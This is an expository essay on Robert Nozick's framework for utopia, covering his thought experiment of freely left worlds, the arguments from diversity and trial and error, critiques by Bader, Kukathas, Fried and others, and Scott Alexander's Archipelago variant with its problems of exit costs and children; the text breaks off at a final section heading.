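# Nozick's framework for utopia as a model for pluralistic futures after AI

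## Nozick's model of utopia and what the framework is

The framework for utopia is the American philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), for what an ideal society could be when its members disagree about how to live. People may found, join and leave many communities, each with its own idea of the good life, but may not impose their idea on others. Earlier utopian writers had mostly described one perfect community. Nozick calls a society made up of many utopian communities a meta-utopia.

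The framework takes up the last of the book's three parts. In the first two, Nozick argues from individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that people hold these rights before any government or contract exists, and that the rights are negative, meaning that they forbid others to do certain things to a person, even for the sake of a larger social good, but oblige nobody to help. In Part I Nozick answers the anarchist, who thinks that every state violates such rights by monopolising force. He argues that a minimal state, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and to enforcing contracts, could arise from a stateless condition without violating anyone's rights. In Part II he argues that a larger state, which forces some citizens to aid others or bans things for people's own good, does violate rights.

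A reader could accept all of that and still find the minimal state uninspiring. Nozick raises this complaint himself when he asks whether anyone would man barricades for it. In Part III he tries to show that the minimal state is what survives of the utopian tradition once we take that tradition seriously. He wants this argument to support the minimal state independently, so he leaves the moral arguments for liberty out of the chapter. (He presented the chapter at a symposium in 1969, before drafting the other nine in 1971 and 1972.) This independence matters because Nozick admits that he has no precise theory of where the rights come from, and critics have pressed him on it ever since. Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that someone who rejects those rights must still answer the argument in Part III.

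### A world that anyone may leave

Nozick begins with the idea that utopia ought to be the best of all possible worlds. It has to be the best for each person in it, but people with different priorities will choose different worlds. *What is Utopia?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) gives the example of two people who agree that work and family both matter but disagree about which comes first. Nozick uses a thought experiment to work out what it could mean for a world to be best for everyone in it.

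Suppose Maya can create any world by imagining it. She can leave out people now alive and include people who have never existed. But her inhabitants are as real as she is, and each of them has the same power. Any of them can stay in Maya's world or imagine another and move there, where everyone again has this power. If enough people leave, Maya may give up on what remains and start over. Does this process of creating and leaving worlds ever settle?

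Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave it for any other such world they can imagine. He calls a world that bars some of them from leaving an *east-berlin*, after the walled-off half of the city. An association is *stable* when no member can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and that they believe would itself be stable. The belief condition excludes unrealistic alternatives. Someone might prefer a world in which everybody else serves them, but everybody else would leave it, so that preference doesn't make their current association unstable. Excluding east-berlins matters just as much, because people staying in a world they can't leave doesn't show that they like it.

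Bader defines a world as utopian if and only if it is stable. The inhabitants judge their world by their own standards rather than by an outside theory of the good life. On Bader's reading, they judge only its institutions, so a utopia in this sense could still be miserable for reasons that no institution controls.

The definition is circular because it uses the word "stable". Nozick conceded that this made it inadequate as an explanation. Bader thinks the circularity is harmless because the definition can be unpacked step by step. A world is stable if nobody in it prefers another, or if every world that somebody prefers is unstable, which means that somebody there prefers a third world that is stable, and so on. But this process does not always settle which worlds are stable. If there are only two worlds, and someone in each prefers the other, we can consistently call either one stable and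 the other unstable. If there are three worlds in a ring, each containing someone who prefers the next, no consistent labelling is possible. It would be cleaner to call a world stable only if nobody in it can imagine a better one, though far fewer worlds would qualify.

### What each member can ask for

Even this loose notion of stability rules out many arrangements. Maya cannot make herself absolute monarch and live off everyone else's work, because her subjects would be better off in the same world without her and would move there. The same is true of two exploiters, or ten. In general, if A is the set of people in a stable association, there is no smaller group within A whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. If there were, they would secede. Economists have a closely related idea, the *core* of a game, which is the set of allocations that no coalition can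 improve on for all its members by separating from the rest.

From here Nozick turns the question of who leaves into a question of who gets in. The others' choice between staying with Maya and setting up without her comes down to the same comparison as a choice about admitting her as a newcomer. Treat them for simplicity as a single unit, and write U for how well off they are. They will have her only if

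U(with Maya) ≥ U(without Maya),

or in other words only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to get it. That is the most she can ask for. She need not accept much less, either, because an association that offers her less than her presence is worth will lose her to another that offers slightly more and still comes out ahead. And since she can imagine as many rival bidders as she likes, they cannot collude to keep the offers down. She ends up with roughly what her presence adds for the others, which economists call her marginal contribution.

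An example with invented numbers may help. Ana, Ben and Cal live together and produce 30 units of value a year. If one of them left, the other two would produce less:

| Who leaves | What the other two produce | What the leaver's presence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 14 |
| Ben | 20 | 10 |
| Cal | 24 | 6 |

If Cal demands 10 of the 30 units, Ana and Ben are left with 20. They could make 24 by themselves, so they leave. If they offer Cal only 3, another similar pair, who would also gain 6 from having Cal around, can offer 4 and still profit. A third pair can offer 5, and the bidding stops at about 6. The same reasoning gives Ben 10 and Ana 14, and the three shares add up to the full 30 units.

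They do so because these numbers are convenient. Suppose that every pair could make 24 alone. Then no division of the 30 units holds the three together, because some pair always gets 20 or less. Two of them leave and share their 24 equally. The third, who makes next to nothing alone, then offers one of the two 13 and keeps 11, and the regrouping continues. Nozick acknowledges that nothing in the set-up guarantees that stable associations exist. His own illustration is a community whose total income is the square of its membership. With equal shares, each of n members gets n, so a larger community always beats a smaller one and people never stop moving. He calls his argument intuitive and offers no proof. His conclusion is that people receive about what they contribute if stable associations exist and competition works as it does in an economist's market.

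This picture is less mercenary than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a person's gain from being in an association can differ from what the others give up for that person. Someone may greatly value ordinary company that the others lose nothing by providing. This improves the prospects for stable associations, and it is also why Nozick expects nobody to choose to be a "queen bee" among admiring inferiors when they could live among people of varied talents equal to their own. Second, the result does not imply that people should be paid according to their contribution. People may give their share away. If all the inhabitants of a world accept some other principle, such as equal division, they live by it, and a dissenter moves to a world of like-minded people.

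The bidding would break down if Maya could decide what her inhabitants want. She could imagine people who want above all to be her slaves. No rival could attract them, so her world would count as stable only because she had designed them to stay. Nozick therefore forbids anyone to imagine a world from whose description it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live in it, or most want to live with a certain person and obey. Maya might instead give them a childhood that she knows will condition them to want the same thing, so he extends the rule to whatever she knows will follow causally, since she can't exploit effects she doesn't know about. Bader suggests the simpler fix of letting chance pick the inhabitants. Under Nozick's rule, Maya may still imagine people who share a general principle, even one that happens to suit her, and he grants that some of these principles could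 be atrocious. The rule is ad hoc, and he adds exceptions as people find more loopholes. It also has no obvious counterpart outside the model, where communities bring up many of the people who will later decide whether to stay.

### From imagined worlds to actual communities

Nobody can found a real village by imagining it. What corresponds to the model in our world, according to Nozick, is a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish to, and shape as they like. This arrangement is the framework. He is frank about how far it falls short of the model:

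- People have to make do with the companions who exist. Someone may long for a kind of community that too few others want.
- Communities get in each other's way. An imagined world affects another only by drawing off its members, whereas actual communities quarrel and sometimes attack, so they need defence and some means of settling disputes.
- It costs something to find out what other communities there are and what they are like, and it costs more to move.
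- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, so that they don't leave.

These gaps seriously weaken the inference that people who stay in a community approve of it. In the model, a person who stays has found nothing better. In life, as Bader argues, people may also stay because moving costs too much or because somebody is forcing them. Bader amends the definition for real communities so that a community is utopian if and only if it would be stable with no coercion and no costs of moving. Migration figures alone cannot show whether a community meets this definition, because it depends on what people would do in conditions that never hold.

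Nozick has a different worry, which he takes from the economics of the "second best". When we cannot meet every condition of an ideal, meeting as many as possible may be worse than deliberately breaking a few more to compensate. So even if the model is appealing, its closest real-world imitation may not be. Nozick says that his arguments will "make a case for (but not establish)" the framework over arrangements still further from the model. That case therefore has to rest on how much people differ, the merits of trial and error over planning, and the hope that rival utopians could all accept the framework.

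Nozick uses "meta-utopia" to mean the environment in which people are free to try utopian experiments. Under Bader's stricter definition, a framework is a meta-utopia if and only if every association within it is utopian, meaning that no member of any association would rather be in another community that they think would last. A country that had just adopted the framework would have a meta-utopia in Nozick's sense but almost certainly not in Bader's. Nozick makes a similar point when he says that ten minutes after the framework is adopted, things would be no different than now. He places his hopes in what people would build over a long period, and refuses to guess what that would be.

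### What people may and may not do

Under the framework, anyone may start any sort of community that doesn't stop the framework from working. Nozick's list of possible founders includes monks, libertines, capitalists, communists and crackpots. The wider society may not ban a community for its members' own good. It may not even impose waiting periods or compulsory information programmes on people who want to join, which is in tension with his concern about communities that hide the alternatives. He would also let people stagnate, since the framework allows experiment but does not require it.

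Under the framework, nobody may force a way of life on others. Nozick calls someone willing to do so an imperialist utopian. Bader corrects a common misreading by noting that the framework forbids imperialist conduct but allows imperialist communities. A sect may believe that the whole world should live by its rules, and may live by them itself, as long as it doesn't force them on others.

Nozick gives a central authority the task of enforcing the framework. It prevents communities from invading others or seizing their people or assets, settles conflicts that communities can't settle peacefully, and protects each individual's right to leave. He leaves much else open, including what form the authority should take, how to keep it within its powers, and what happens when the person leaving has debts or children. Different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from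 each other. He would permanently fix one feature, which is that the framework stays voluntary. He accepts the uncomfortable implication that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. If everyone signed away their freedom in such contracts, the framework would stop operating until their children came of age.

Nozick concludes that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, but Part III does not fully support this conclusion. To stop communities from seizing one another's assets, an authority must know who owns what, and the thought experiment contains no theory of property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that we have to presume the framework enforces the same rules of personal freedom, property and contract as the minimal state, though Nozick never quite says so.

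### Strict communities and the nation around them

The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be, and Nozick thinks it possible that none would be. A community may restrict which books circulate, regulate sexual behaviour, run its members' lives for their own good, or have no capitalist institutions. Nozick allows this because people in a free society may contract into restrictions that a government could not rightly impose on them.

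Nozick's view raises the question of why a community may impose rules that a nation may not. A kibbutz, one of Israel's collective settlements, may redistribute income among its members and make sharing a condition of membership. Nozick argues that a nation that did this would violate rights, because people are entitled to opt out of a nation's schemes without emigrating. He denies that the difference depends on people having more communities than nations to choose from. If almost everybody wanted communism, so that no other kind of community could survive, a lone dissenter would have to conform or do without a community. Even then, nobody would have violated his rights, because he has no right to other people's help in making his nonconformity workable.

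Nozick explains the difference by noting that members of a small community, which he calls face-to-face, can't avoid nonconformists, whose conduct changes the surroundings they all live in. Citizens of a nation may hate knowing that nonconformists exist, but they need not meet them. He adds that members of a face-to-face community can jointly own its land and so make rules for it, whereas citizens do not jointly own their nation's territory.

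Neither answer covers every case. A religious community of half a million people is not face-to-face, so by the first test its rules ought to be as suspect as a nation's. Joint ownership would justify those rules, but a large enough group that owned all its land in common would effectively be a nation, and could then tax and forbid as it pleased. Small communities also raise problems when their land is not jointly owned. Nozick asks whether the majority in a village may ban nudity on the public street because it offends them. If so, may they also ban anyone from appearing there without a badge showing that he has given some share of his income to the needy, because that offends them too? He says he doesn't see a clear answer to these questions, and leaves them open.

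## The arguments for the framework and the objections to them

### People are different

Nozick's first argument for the framework needs no imaginary worlds. It runs as follows:

1. People value different things, and people who value the same things weigh them differently.
2. No society can realise every good at once, so each has to give up some goods for the sake of others.
3. No single set of sacrifices is best for everyone.
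4. So utopia will contain many kinds of community, and people will choose among them.

Nozick presents the first two points as separate arguments for the framework, but each depends on the other. If everyone agreed about what matters and how much, one compromise would be best for all. Disagreement about how to weigh different goods would hardly matter if a society could realise all of them at once.

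To support the first point, Nozick lists some three dozen people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi, Henry Ford and Bobby Fischer, and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them. He asks whether it would be rural or urban, luxurious or austere, and whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. He adds that no utopian author makes everyone in his society live exactly the same life, and he suspects that the reasons for this also count against having just one kind of community.

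However, people suited to different lives don't necessarily need different communities. A large city can hold nuns, gamblers and chess players. Nozick recognizes this, since he lists as a separate possibility that different lives are best for different people while one kind of community is best for them all. His argument needs people to disagree about things that a community has to settle for everyone, such as whether to keep or abolish private property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it puzzling that Nozick expects people to seek out others like themselves, and adds that his case doesn't require it. The framework allows mixed cities, but the more people are content to live in them, the less this argument shows that anyone needs a wide choice of communities.

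The argument can hold even if the best life for each person is a matter of objective fact rather than taste. The best life may still vary from person to person, as the right diet does, and different lives may need different communities. Or a wide range of very different lives may tie for best. Nozick says either possibility is enough for his purposes. His argument fails only if one kind of community is best for everybody. In that case, as Bader points out, a single kind of community would be the right outcome, because diversity has no value of its own in Nozick's theory.

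Objective values cause more trouble for the last step, where people choose. If a life can be best for someone who doesn't think so, people may choose badly. A wise planner could then accept that utopia needs many communities and assign everyone to the right one. Bader suggests that a believer in objective values might count a society as utopian only if its members also recognise it as best. That would stop the planner from leaving people permanently in places they dislike, but it wouldn't show that people would find the right place themselves. Nozick replies that would-be planners are obviously fallible too, and he agrees with Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on democracy, that people learn to use freedom well only by being free. He admits that the view he is answering deserves a longer discussion. A better answer to the planner is that nobody knows enough to do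 the planning.

### Trying societies out

Nozick develops this answer by granting his opponents their main claim. "Suppose (falsely)", he writes, that one kind of society is best for all. He then asks how anyone would find out what it is like. One method is a *design device*, in which people work out what the best society is and then model everything on it. The other is a *filter device*, which starts with a large set of alternatives and eliminates the ones that fail.

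Nozick prefers filtering to design because people and the relations among them are too complicated for anyone to work out the best society in advance. He imagines cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them don't also apply to us. Recognising a fault generally takes less knowledge than designing something faultless. Some faults appear only when people live under a plan, so computer simulation isn't enough, and many actual communities must try out different patterns. In the framework, people do the filtering themselves by leaving or changing the communities they dislike.

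Founders may still design their own communities in as much detail as they like. Nozick also expects the filter and the candidates to improve each other. As communities get better, people reject arrangements they once accepted, and the ideas for new communities improve too. Unlike biological evolution, the process can easily return to a rejected idea, because people keep records of it and may find that it suits new conditions.

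This filter removes communities that people don't want to live in, which may not be the same as removing bad ones. In a 1978 magazine article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Nozick asked how many people would choose socialism if both it and the alternative were reasonably attractive. He used Israel as his test, noting that about 6 per cent of its adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz. That figure may measure how much the kibbutz appealed to Israelis in the 1970s, but we can't infer from it whether the other 94 per cent would have lived better there.

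The filter can fail even by people's own standards. Bader lists several reasons, besides the cost of moving, why a second-rate community might survive. Its members might all prefer to live somewhere new, but only if the others came too, so nobody goes first. They might wrongly believe that a better community would soon collapse. Or they might know they ought to leave but lack the willpower.

A further problem is that each community might suit its own members while the overall pattern of communities suited nobody, and no one can escape a bad overall pattern by moving to another community. Nozick raises a similar problem in a footnote about a "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose their children's traits, within certain moral limits, so that no central body decides what future human beings will be like. The parents' choices might upset the ratio of boys to girls. A government could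 require clinics to pair each couple wanting a boy with a couple wanting a girl, but Nozick concedes that the ratio would be harder to maintain in a purely libertarian system.

Nozick could reply that utopian thinking aims to find communities that people will want to live in. That is a good reply to someone who judges communities by their members' standards, but he is addressing people who believe in one objectively best society, and they need some reason to think that free choice leads towards it. Nozick says that people's willingness to live in a community must be at least a side effect of successful design. This makes popularity necessary for success, but a popular community could still fall well short of the best. He also says that the framework is the best way to convince large numbers of people that they have found the best society, and to keep that society stable once they have, but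 that he can't give the arguments for these claims there.

The argument for filtering also doesn't favor Nozick's filter over others. He concedes this in another footnote, though he can't think of a rival process in which the filter and the candidates would improve each other as much. He also concedes that our inability to write perfect rules in advance doesn't show that each person should judge for himself, since courts regularly apply imperfect rules to particular cases. Bader adds that people in the framework might experiment too little, in which case they would find good communities faster under a more extensive state that paid them to try new things.

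Treating the framework as a means to an end also weakens the rights within it. Bader imagines a community that would fail without one man, who would rather live elsewhere. If the aim is to have as many people as possible in the communities they like best, forcing him to stay could serve that aim, because only he would lose his ideal community and everyone else would keep theirs. Nozick thinks nobody may do this to him, but the filter argument alone doesn't rule it out.

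These weaknesses matter more if the case for the framework depends heavily on the filter argument. Bader says that readers often mistake it for Nozick's main argument in Part III, when it is only a reply to people who believe in one best society, as the word "falsely" shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, puts our ignorance at the centre of the case for the framework. Bader is right about the word, but Nozick also says that his arguments become stronger when we drop the false assumption that there is one best society. If different communities suit different people, there is even more to find out, since we must also learn which community suits whom. The filter argument therefore also works against the wise planner, but only if people are better than planners at noticing when their own lives are going badly. That seems likely for many things people care about but doubtful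 for others, such as the slow effects of an upbringing.

### Common ground for rival utopians

A third argument is for utopians who disagree with one another. Each favours a different pattern of society and thinks that good and rational people would see its merits and adopt it freely. So each should agree that the framework would suit a society of good people, and those who expect such a society one day should agree that the framework will be appropriate then. Since people may found any sort of community within the framework, it doesn't rule out any utopian vision, though it doesn't guarantee that any will be realised. Rival utopians could therefore work together to set it up, each expecting people to choose their own pattern.

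How warmly they would do so depends on what they want from other people. Nozick distinguishes three types:

- *Existential* utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who would like to live in it. They can support the framework wholeheartedly.
- *Missionary* utopians want everyone to live in one kind of community but will only use persuasion. They can support the framework because it lets them preach, though they see no particular merit in the variety it allows.
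- *Imperialist* utopians are willing to use force. They will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

Despite this agreement, utopians may still fight over what to do now, because Nozick claims only that nearly all of them will accept the framework sooner or later. A revolutionary who thinks that people today are too corrupt to choose well can accept the framework for their grandchildren and insist on force until then. Nozick also describes a more stubborn opponent, who believes that one pattern is best even for corrupt people, that they will never choose it, and that nothing can reform them. This person concludes that somebody must impose the pattern forever.

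Another objection is that people may accept the framework without being inspired by it, whereas Nozick had set out to show that the minimal state could inspire people. Bader argues that every attractive feature of the framework appeals only to people with particular values. Someone who loves variety or individual choice may find it inspiring, while someone who thinks that everyone should live under one faith may accept it as a truce but has no reason to fight for it.

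Even as a truce, the framework may not be neutral. In *Stability and Utopia; A Critique of Nozick's Framework Argument*, Mark Fowler says that nothing in Nozick's theory is both new and good. One of his objections, which Bader quotes, is that communities will see the minimal state as forcing its own ideals on them. Although they may choose how to live, they didn't agree to the rule that lets everyone else do the same.

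Bader concedes that any such arrangement is imposed on people who would prefer a different one. He defends the framework by asking which preferences a utopia could satisfy for everyone at once. If Ruth wants to live in a convent and Sam wants to live in a commune, both can have what they want. But if Ruth also wants Sam to live in a convent, one of them must be disappointed. The same happens if they want different rules for the society that contains both communities. So Bader counts only people's preferences about their own community, because these are the only ones that can in principle all be satisfied together. He argues that the minimal state is the most extensive state that always leaves room for satisfying them. On this view, the framework stops Ruth from forcing Sam into the convent because a society in which she did so could not be best for each of its members.

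Some critics have argued that Nozick can't exclude imperialists without bringing in the moral case for liberty, which he had promised to leave out. Bader thinks his reply avoids this, because it follows from what utopia means. But it follows only if utopia has to be best for each person in it, by that person's own standards. An imperialist who thinks the best society is the one most pleasing to God has no reason to accept this definition, which gives everyone's wishes equal standing. The requirement therefore has much of the same effect as a moral premise about equal respect.

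The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another solution, which is to exclude imperialists on the grounds that nobody can easily tell which society is best. Sensible utopians will therefore favour a process in which people try communities and leave them, and that process doesn't include conquest. One objection is that a contest without rules would teach us more, since it would also show which communities can defend themselves. The encyclopedia answers that we would still learn this, because peaceful communities would have to work out how to protect themselves together. One might add that winning a war is poor evidence that life among the winners is good. However, an appeal to ignorance can persuade only imperialists who have doubts, because those who are certain think they have nothing left to discover.

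### Is the framework the minimal state?

Even if every utopian accepted the framework, they might not be accepting the minimal state, although Nozick says the two are equivalent. Bader argues that the common-ground argument sets only an upper limit on the state. If a state bans gambling everywhere, anyone whose ideal community includes a casino can't have that community. If nobody wants to gamble, the ban has no effect. So in a society where everyone belonged to their ideal community, any state would in effect do no more than a minimal one.

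This reasoning leaves open whether utopia would be better off with no state, or with what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state, which monopolises force but protects only those who pay. Like the thought experiment, the reasoning lacks a theory of property.

Bader's most disturbing objection concerns how a society becomes stable. Whether a community counts as utopian under the definition depends only on whether its current members would rather be elsewhere. If ten members of a hundred-person commune want to leave and the others kill them, everyone who remains is content, and the commune is utopian. The same is true if the others brainwash the ten into loving the commune, or even if they drag in strangers from outside who end up wanting to stay. In his thought experiment, Nozick forbade people to imagine inhabitants designed to want their world, but the definition of a utopian community contains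 no such rule. One could add that a community must acquire its members and their preferences fairly, but defining "fairly" would require the kind of moral theory that Part III was supposed to do without.

Parts I and II of Nozick's book conflict with Part III in one case. Suppose a woman signs a contract to stay in a community for ten years and wants to leave after three. According to Parts I and II, the community may hold her to it, because enforcing a valid contract isn't coercion. According to the argument of Part III, keeping her there against her present wishes makes the community less than utopian, even though she agreed to stay. Bader concludes that it is most charitable to read Part III as extra support for a minimal state already justified on other grounds. That reading weakens Part III considerably, because Nozick had hoped it would persuade readers who reject his theory of rights.

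The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, goes further and denies that the framework and the minimal state are equivalent. He thinks that Nozick's utopia is possible only without a state, and that Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy. Even a minimal state may tax its citizens to pay for police, courts and an army, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*. Kukathas worries that such taxes could destroy communities that produce little surplus. A state that protects the right to leave must also decide how easy leaving should be, and may decide badly. More generally, he argues that a state always offers its own way of life rather than merely a framework, and that it can tax and reshape society to defend its interests.

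The libertarian writer Mark Friedman replies to Kukathas in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on his blog Natural Rights Libertarian. He says Kukathas is criticising how actual states have behaved, whereas Nozick has to show only that an ideal minimal state is consistent with the framework. If peaceful people would move from anarchy to such a state by voluntary steps, as Nozick argues in Part I, anarchists have no grounds for objecting to the result. Friedman adds that he knows of no place where an orderly anarchy now protects people's rights.

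Friedman's last point is a fair challenge to Kukathas's hopes for anarchy, but the rest of his reply is weaker. The worry about taxes applies to an ideal minimal state too, since a poor monastery would have to pay them however well the state behaved. Friedman also relies on Part I, and so gives up the independence that Nozick claimed for Part III. He grants that there are many reasons to doubt that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

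Critics have also attacked Nozick's distinction between a nation, which may not force people to share, and a community, which may. In *Begging the Question with Style*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2005) argues that Nozick's charm as a writer helps his argument over some of its serious difficulties. According to Friedman's summary, her one objection of substance is to Nozick's claim that offence is unavoidable only in a small community. If the nightly news began to feature polygamists in Utah, the whole nation might be as offended as any village, and by Nozick's reasoning it could ban polygamy. Fried also points to his admission that he has no clear answer about the villagers' charity badges. Nozick was attacking John Rawls's case for redistribution, but Fried remarks that Rawls's followers can live with Nozick's libertarianism if he can't say why offence at meanness is no ground for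 compelling people to give.

In another post, Natural Rights Libertarian's *Utopia In ASU*, Friedman answers that a community's right to enforce its rules never depended on offence. He imagines a silent monastery where one monk plays loud music all night. The other monks may expel him because he makes it impossible to run the monastery for its purpose, and he knew the rules when he joined. Friedman also thinks the badge rule would be tolerable in a small village because people could easily move to the next one, which he believes Nozick took for granted.

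The monastery is a convincing case, but it isn't the one that troubled Nozick. An ordinary village has no founding purpose, and many of its residents never agreed to its rules. A community's rules may also change after someone joins. Nozick's remedy is for people to insist, when they join, on a contract that promises compensation for such changes. This protects people with the foresight and bargaining power to get one, but not people born in the village. The argument that people can easily move is also hard to reconcile with Nozick's view that a lone dissenter among communists has no right to opt out, even with no other community to join. Friedman's version is more humane than Nozick's, but it holds only where people really can leave.

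## Scott Alexander's Archipelago and the right to leave

Friedman's defence of strict communities works only if people can leave them. The same is true of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a widely read later version of the framework that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

Alexander seems to have reached the idea independently. He begins one version of the essay by noting that Nozick had offered it as a libertarian utopia and that the blogger Mencius Moldbug had offered it as a conservative one, called Patchwork. He adds that he was "unaware of either" when he invented Archipelago as an online role-playing game. In the version on Slate Star Codex Abridged, which lacks this opening, he says only that Nozick once proposed a similar idea.

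### The empty islands

Alexander starts from a problem with liberalism. Liberal societies let people do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, the law must ignore a cigarette billboard, even if it leads more people to smoke and get cancer. Alexander thinks this narrow reading ignores real effects of culture (his own diet kept failing because colleagues left open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge). But if indirect harms count too, every faction can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society and try to ban it, which brings back the fights that liberalism was supposed to end.

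Alexander's thought experiment avoids the choice by separating the factions. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a galleon to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends for a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives found communities that allow only wholesome films, and people who want to lose weight found one that bans open doughnut boxes. Most communities have a charter setting out their ideals and system of government, and they invite only people who agree with it. Each community can then regulate indirect harms as strictly as it likes without binding anyone elsewhere.

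The wizard also persuades the communities to form a united government, UniGov. It has considerably more to do than the central authority in Nozick's framework:

| Problem | UniGov | Nozick's central authority |
|---|---|---|
| War | Runs a joint military that stops any invader | Stops communities from invading or seizing others |
| Harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions | Ends them, by force if necessary | Settles conflicts that communities can't settle peacefully |
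| Unwanted media and technology | Stops communities from sending them to others | Has no stated role |
| Children | Enforces strict laws on child-rearing and teaches every child about other communities | Should somehow ensure that children know the alternatives |
| Leaving | Provides free transport and punishes any coercion to stay | Protects the right to leave |
| Having nowhere to go | Runs a capital that admits everyone | Guarantees no place |
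| Leaving to escape taxes | May charge leavers extra | May not force one community to subsidise another |

Alexander describes UniGov as the perfect night-watchman state, apart from its work with children and taxes. Those are large exceptions, and there are others. Nozick's minimal state could not tax people to fly strangers between islands. It also could not ban a broadcast because the audience disliked its message, since Nozick denies that offence violates anyone's rights. But most of UniGov's extra powers address a problem that Nozick noticed and left unsolved. If Alexander is right that communities need all this help to stay voluntary, Nozick's framework needs more than a minimal state.

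In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), by contrast, Kukathas pictures a free society as many competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities above them. He sees even political society as just one association among others. He does not reject the state altogether, as Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) points out, though he sympathises with some forms of anarchism.

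*Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review by the Australian policy writer Andrew Norton, describes Kukathas's reasons. Kukathas puts toleration first, partly because it keeps the peace and partly because people suffer when others force them to act against their conscience. Many other liberals value toleration because it helps people direct their own lives, so they would intervene when a group denies its girls an education, but Kukathas would not. He would give groups no special rights or assistance, but would let them run themselves as illiberally as they like, provided that members can leave. Norton says that most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary for a liberal society, and that Kukathas is unusual in considering them sufficient.

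### When leaving costs too much

Whether they are sufficient depends on what it takes to be free to leave. An exit right means nobody may stop a person from going. Being able to go also requires knowing about somewhere better, being admitted there, and being able to bear whatever is lost by leaving. Elvio Baccarini and Julija Perhat argue in *Living According to Conscience* that Kukathas protects only the right, and that people also need the capability to use it. Norton thinks that in modern Western countries this capability requires at least an education and some alternative means of support. Kukathas later wrote in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) that the nature and scope of the right depend on the group, the society outside it and the status of the person leaving.

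Suppose Lena values life in her present community at 60 and life in another at 80, but the burden of moving would subtract 30. Moving would leave her with 80 − 30 = 50, so she stays. Nobody has coerced her, and her community looks stable, but it isn't the best for her. Under Bader's definition it is not utopian, because she would leave if she could move without that burden.

The exit cost also gives her community's leaders power over her. They can let her life there worsen from 60 to just above 50 without giving her a reason to leave. In Nozick's imaginary worlds, a rival community would draw her away with a better offer long before that.

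Bader leaves open whether a minimal state is the best remedy, since a larger one might reduce the cost of moving. If the state paid half of Lena's costs, moving would leave her with 65, so she would go. But whether the state should pay depends on what the costs are. If the whole 30 is spent on transport and rebuilding her house, society uses 30 to move Lena from a life worth 60 to one worth 80, and the money might do more good elsewhere. If 20 of the 30 is savings that her community confiscates from anyone who leaves, a ban on confiscation would free her without using any resources, though the people she left behind would lose the money.

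UniGov's free ticket covers only the journey, which is rarely the main obstacle to leaving. Alexander acknowledges this, noting that Canada has a developed economy, the same language as the United States, and policies that many Americans say they prefer, yet almost none of them move there. Few people even change states for political reasons. They have homes, friends, families and jobs where they are, and he suspects that only the very poor and the very rich can leave a country easily.

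This weakens his own argument that oppression could not last long if its victims could leave. He imagines factory owners who lose their workers to a communal factory down the road and finally allow a union. That could happen even if only some workers could leave, as long as the owners had to offer everyone the same terms. But if the owners could tell who was stuck, they could improve conditions for those who could leave and keep exploiting the rest.

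Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who also imagines an enormous archipelago with land to spare. Otsuka suggests that if people had workable alternatives and still chose an oppressive society, respect for their choice would require us to accept that society as legitimate. He isn't defending any actual regime. In his argument, a harsh community's legitimacy depends on what alternatives its members have, which the community may not control.

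### Children and people kept ignorant

Children don't choose the community they grow up in. John Stuart Mill defended freedom of association only for adults who had not been forced or deceived, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he recognizes that their community may think it important for them not to know that another community a hundred miles away allows sexual freedom. He doesn't say how to resolve this conflict.

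Alexander extends the right to leave to children. He imagines conservative Christians whose daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wants to leave, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to a community that suits her. If anyone uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov burns their city and salts their fields. Taken literally, this would punish the other children too. Because some children are too young or too frightened to ask for help, UniGov also requires every child to take a class about the other communities and how to reach them.

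The class conflicts with one of UniGov's own rules. Alexander lets each community decide how much contact it has with outside ideas, but he also requires all of them to admit an official who teaches what he calls a non-brainwashed view of the world, which somebody has to define. He also doesn't say how old a child must be to leave without her parents' consent. Even a girl who has learned that other islands exist may still believe that going to one would damn her.

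Kukathas doubts that everyone needs to know the alternatives. Norton recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan, who knows little of the wider world but has friends, family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. He may have an interest in not having his beliefs challenged. Norton accepts that illiberal communities can be good for people, but wants the state to ensure that everyone gets an education and to step in when parents refuse their children medical care. Kukathas answers such proposals with the state's record of failed interventions. Norton thinks that record is a reason for the state to be cautious, but not a reason for it never to intervene.

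The fisherman is a persuasive example because he is content. But the same isolation would keep his unhappy neighbour from learning that she could live differently, and nobody can tell in advance which children will grow up content.

Adults can be ignorant too, and Nozick suggests no remedy for members whose community hides the alternatives from them. Under Alexander's scheme, a woman of fifty in a closed community might know about the other islands only from a childhood lesson, and they may have changed completely since then. Her community could pass Nozick's test of stability simply because she can't imagine anywhere better.

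### Members who promised to stay

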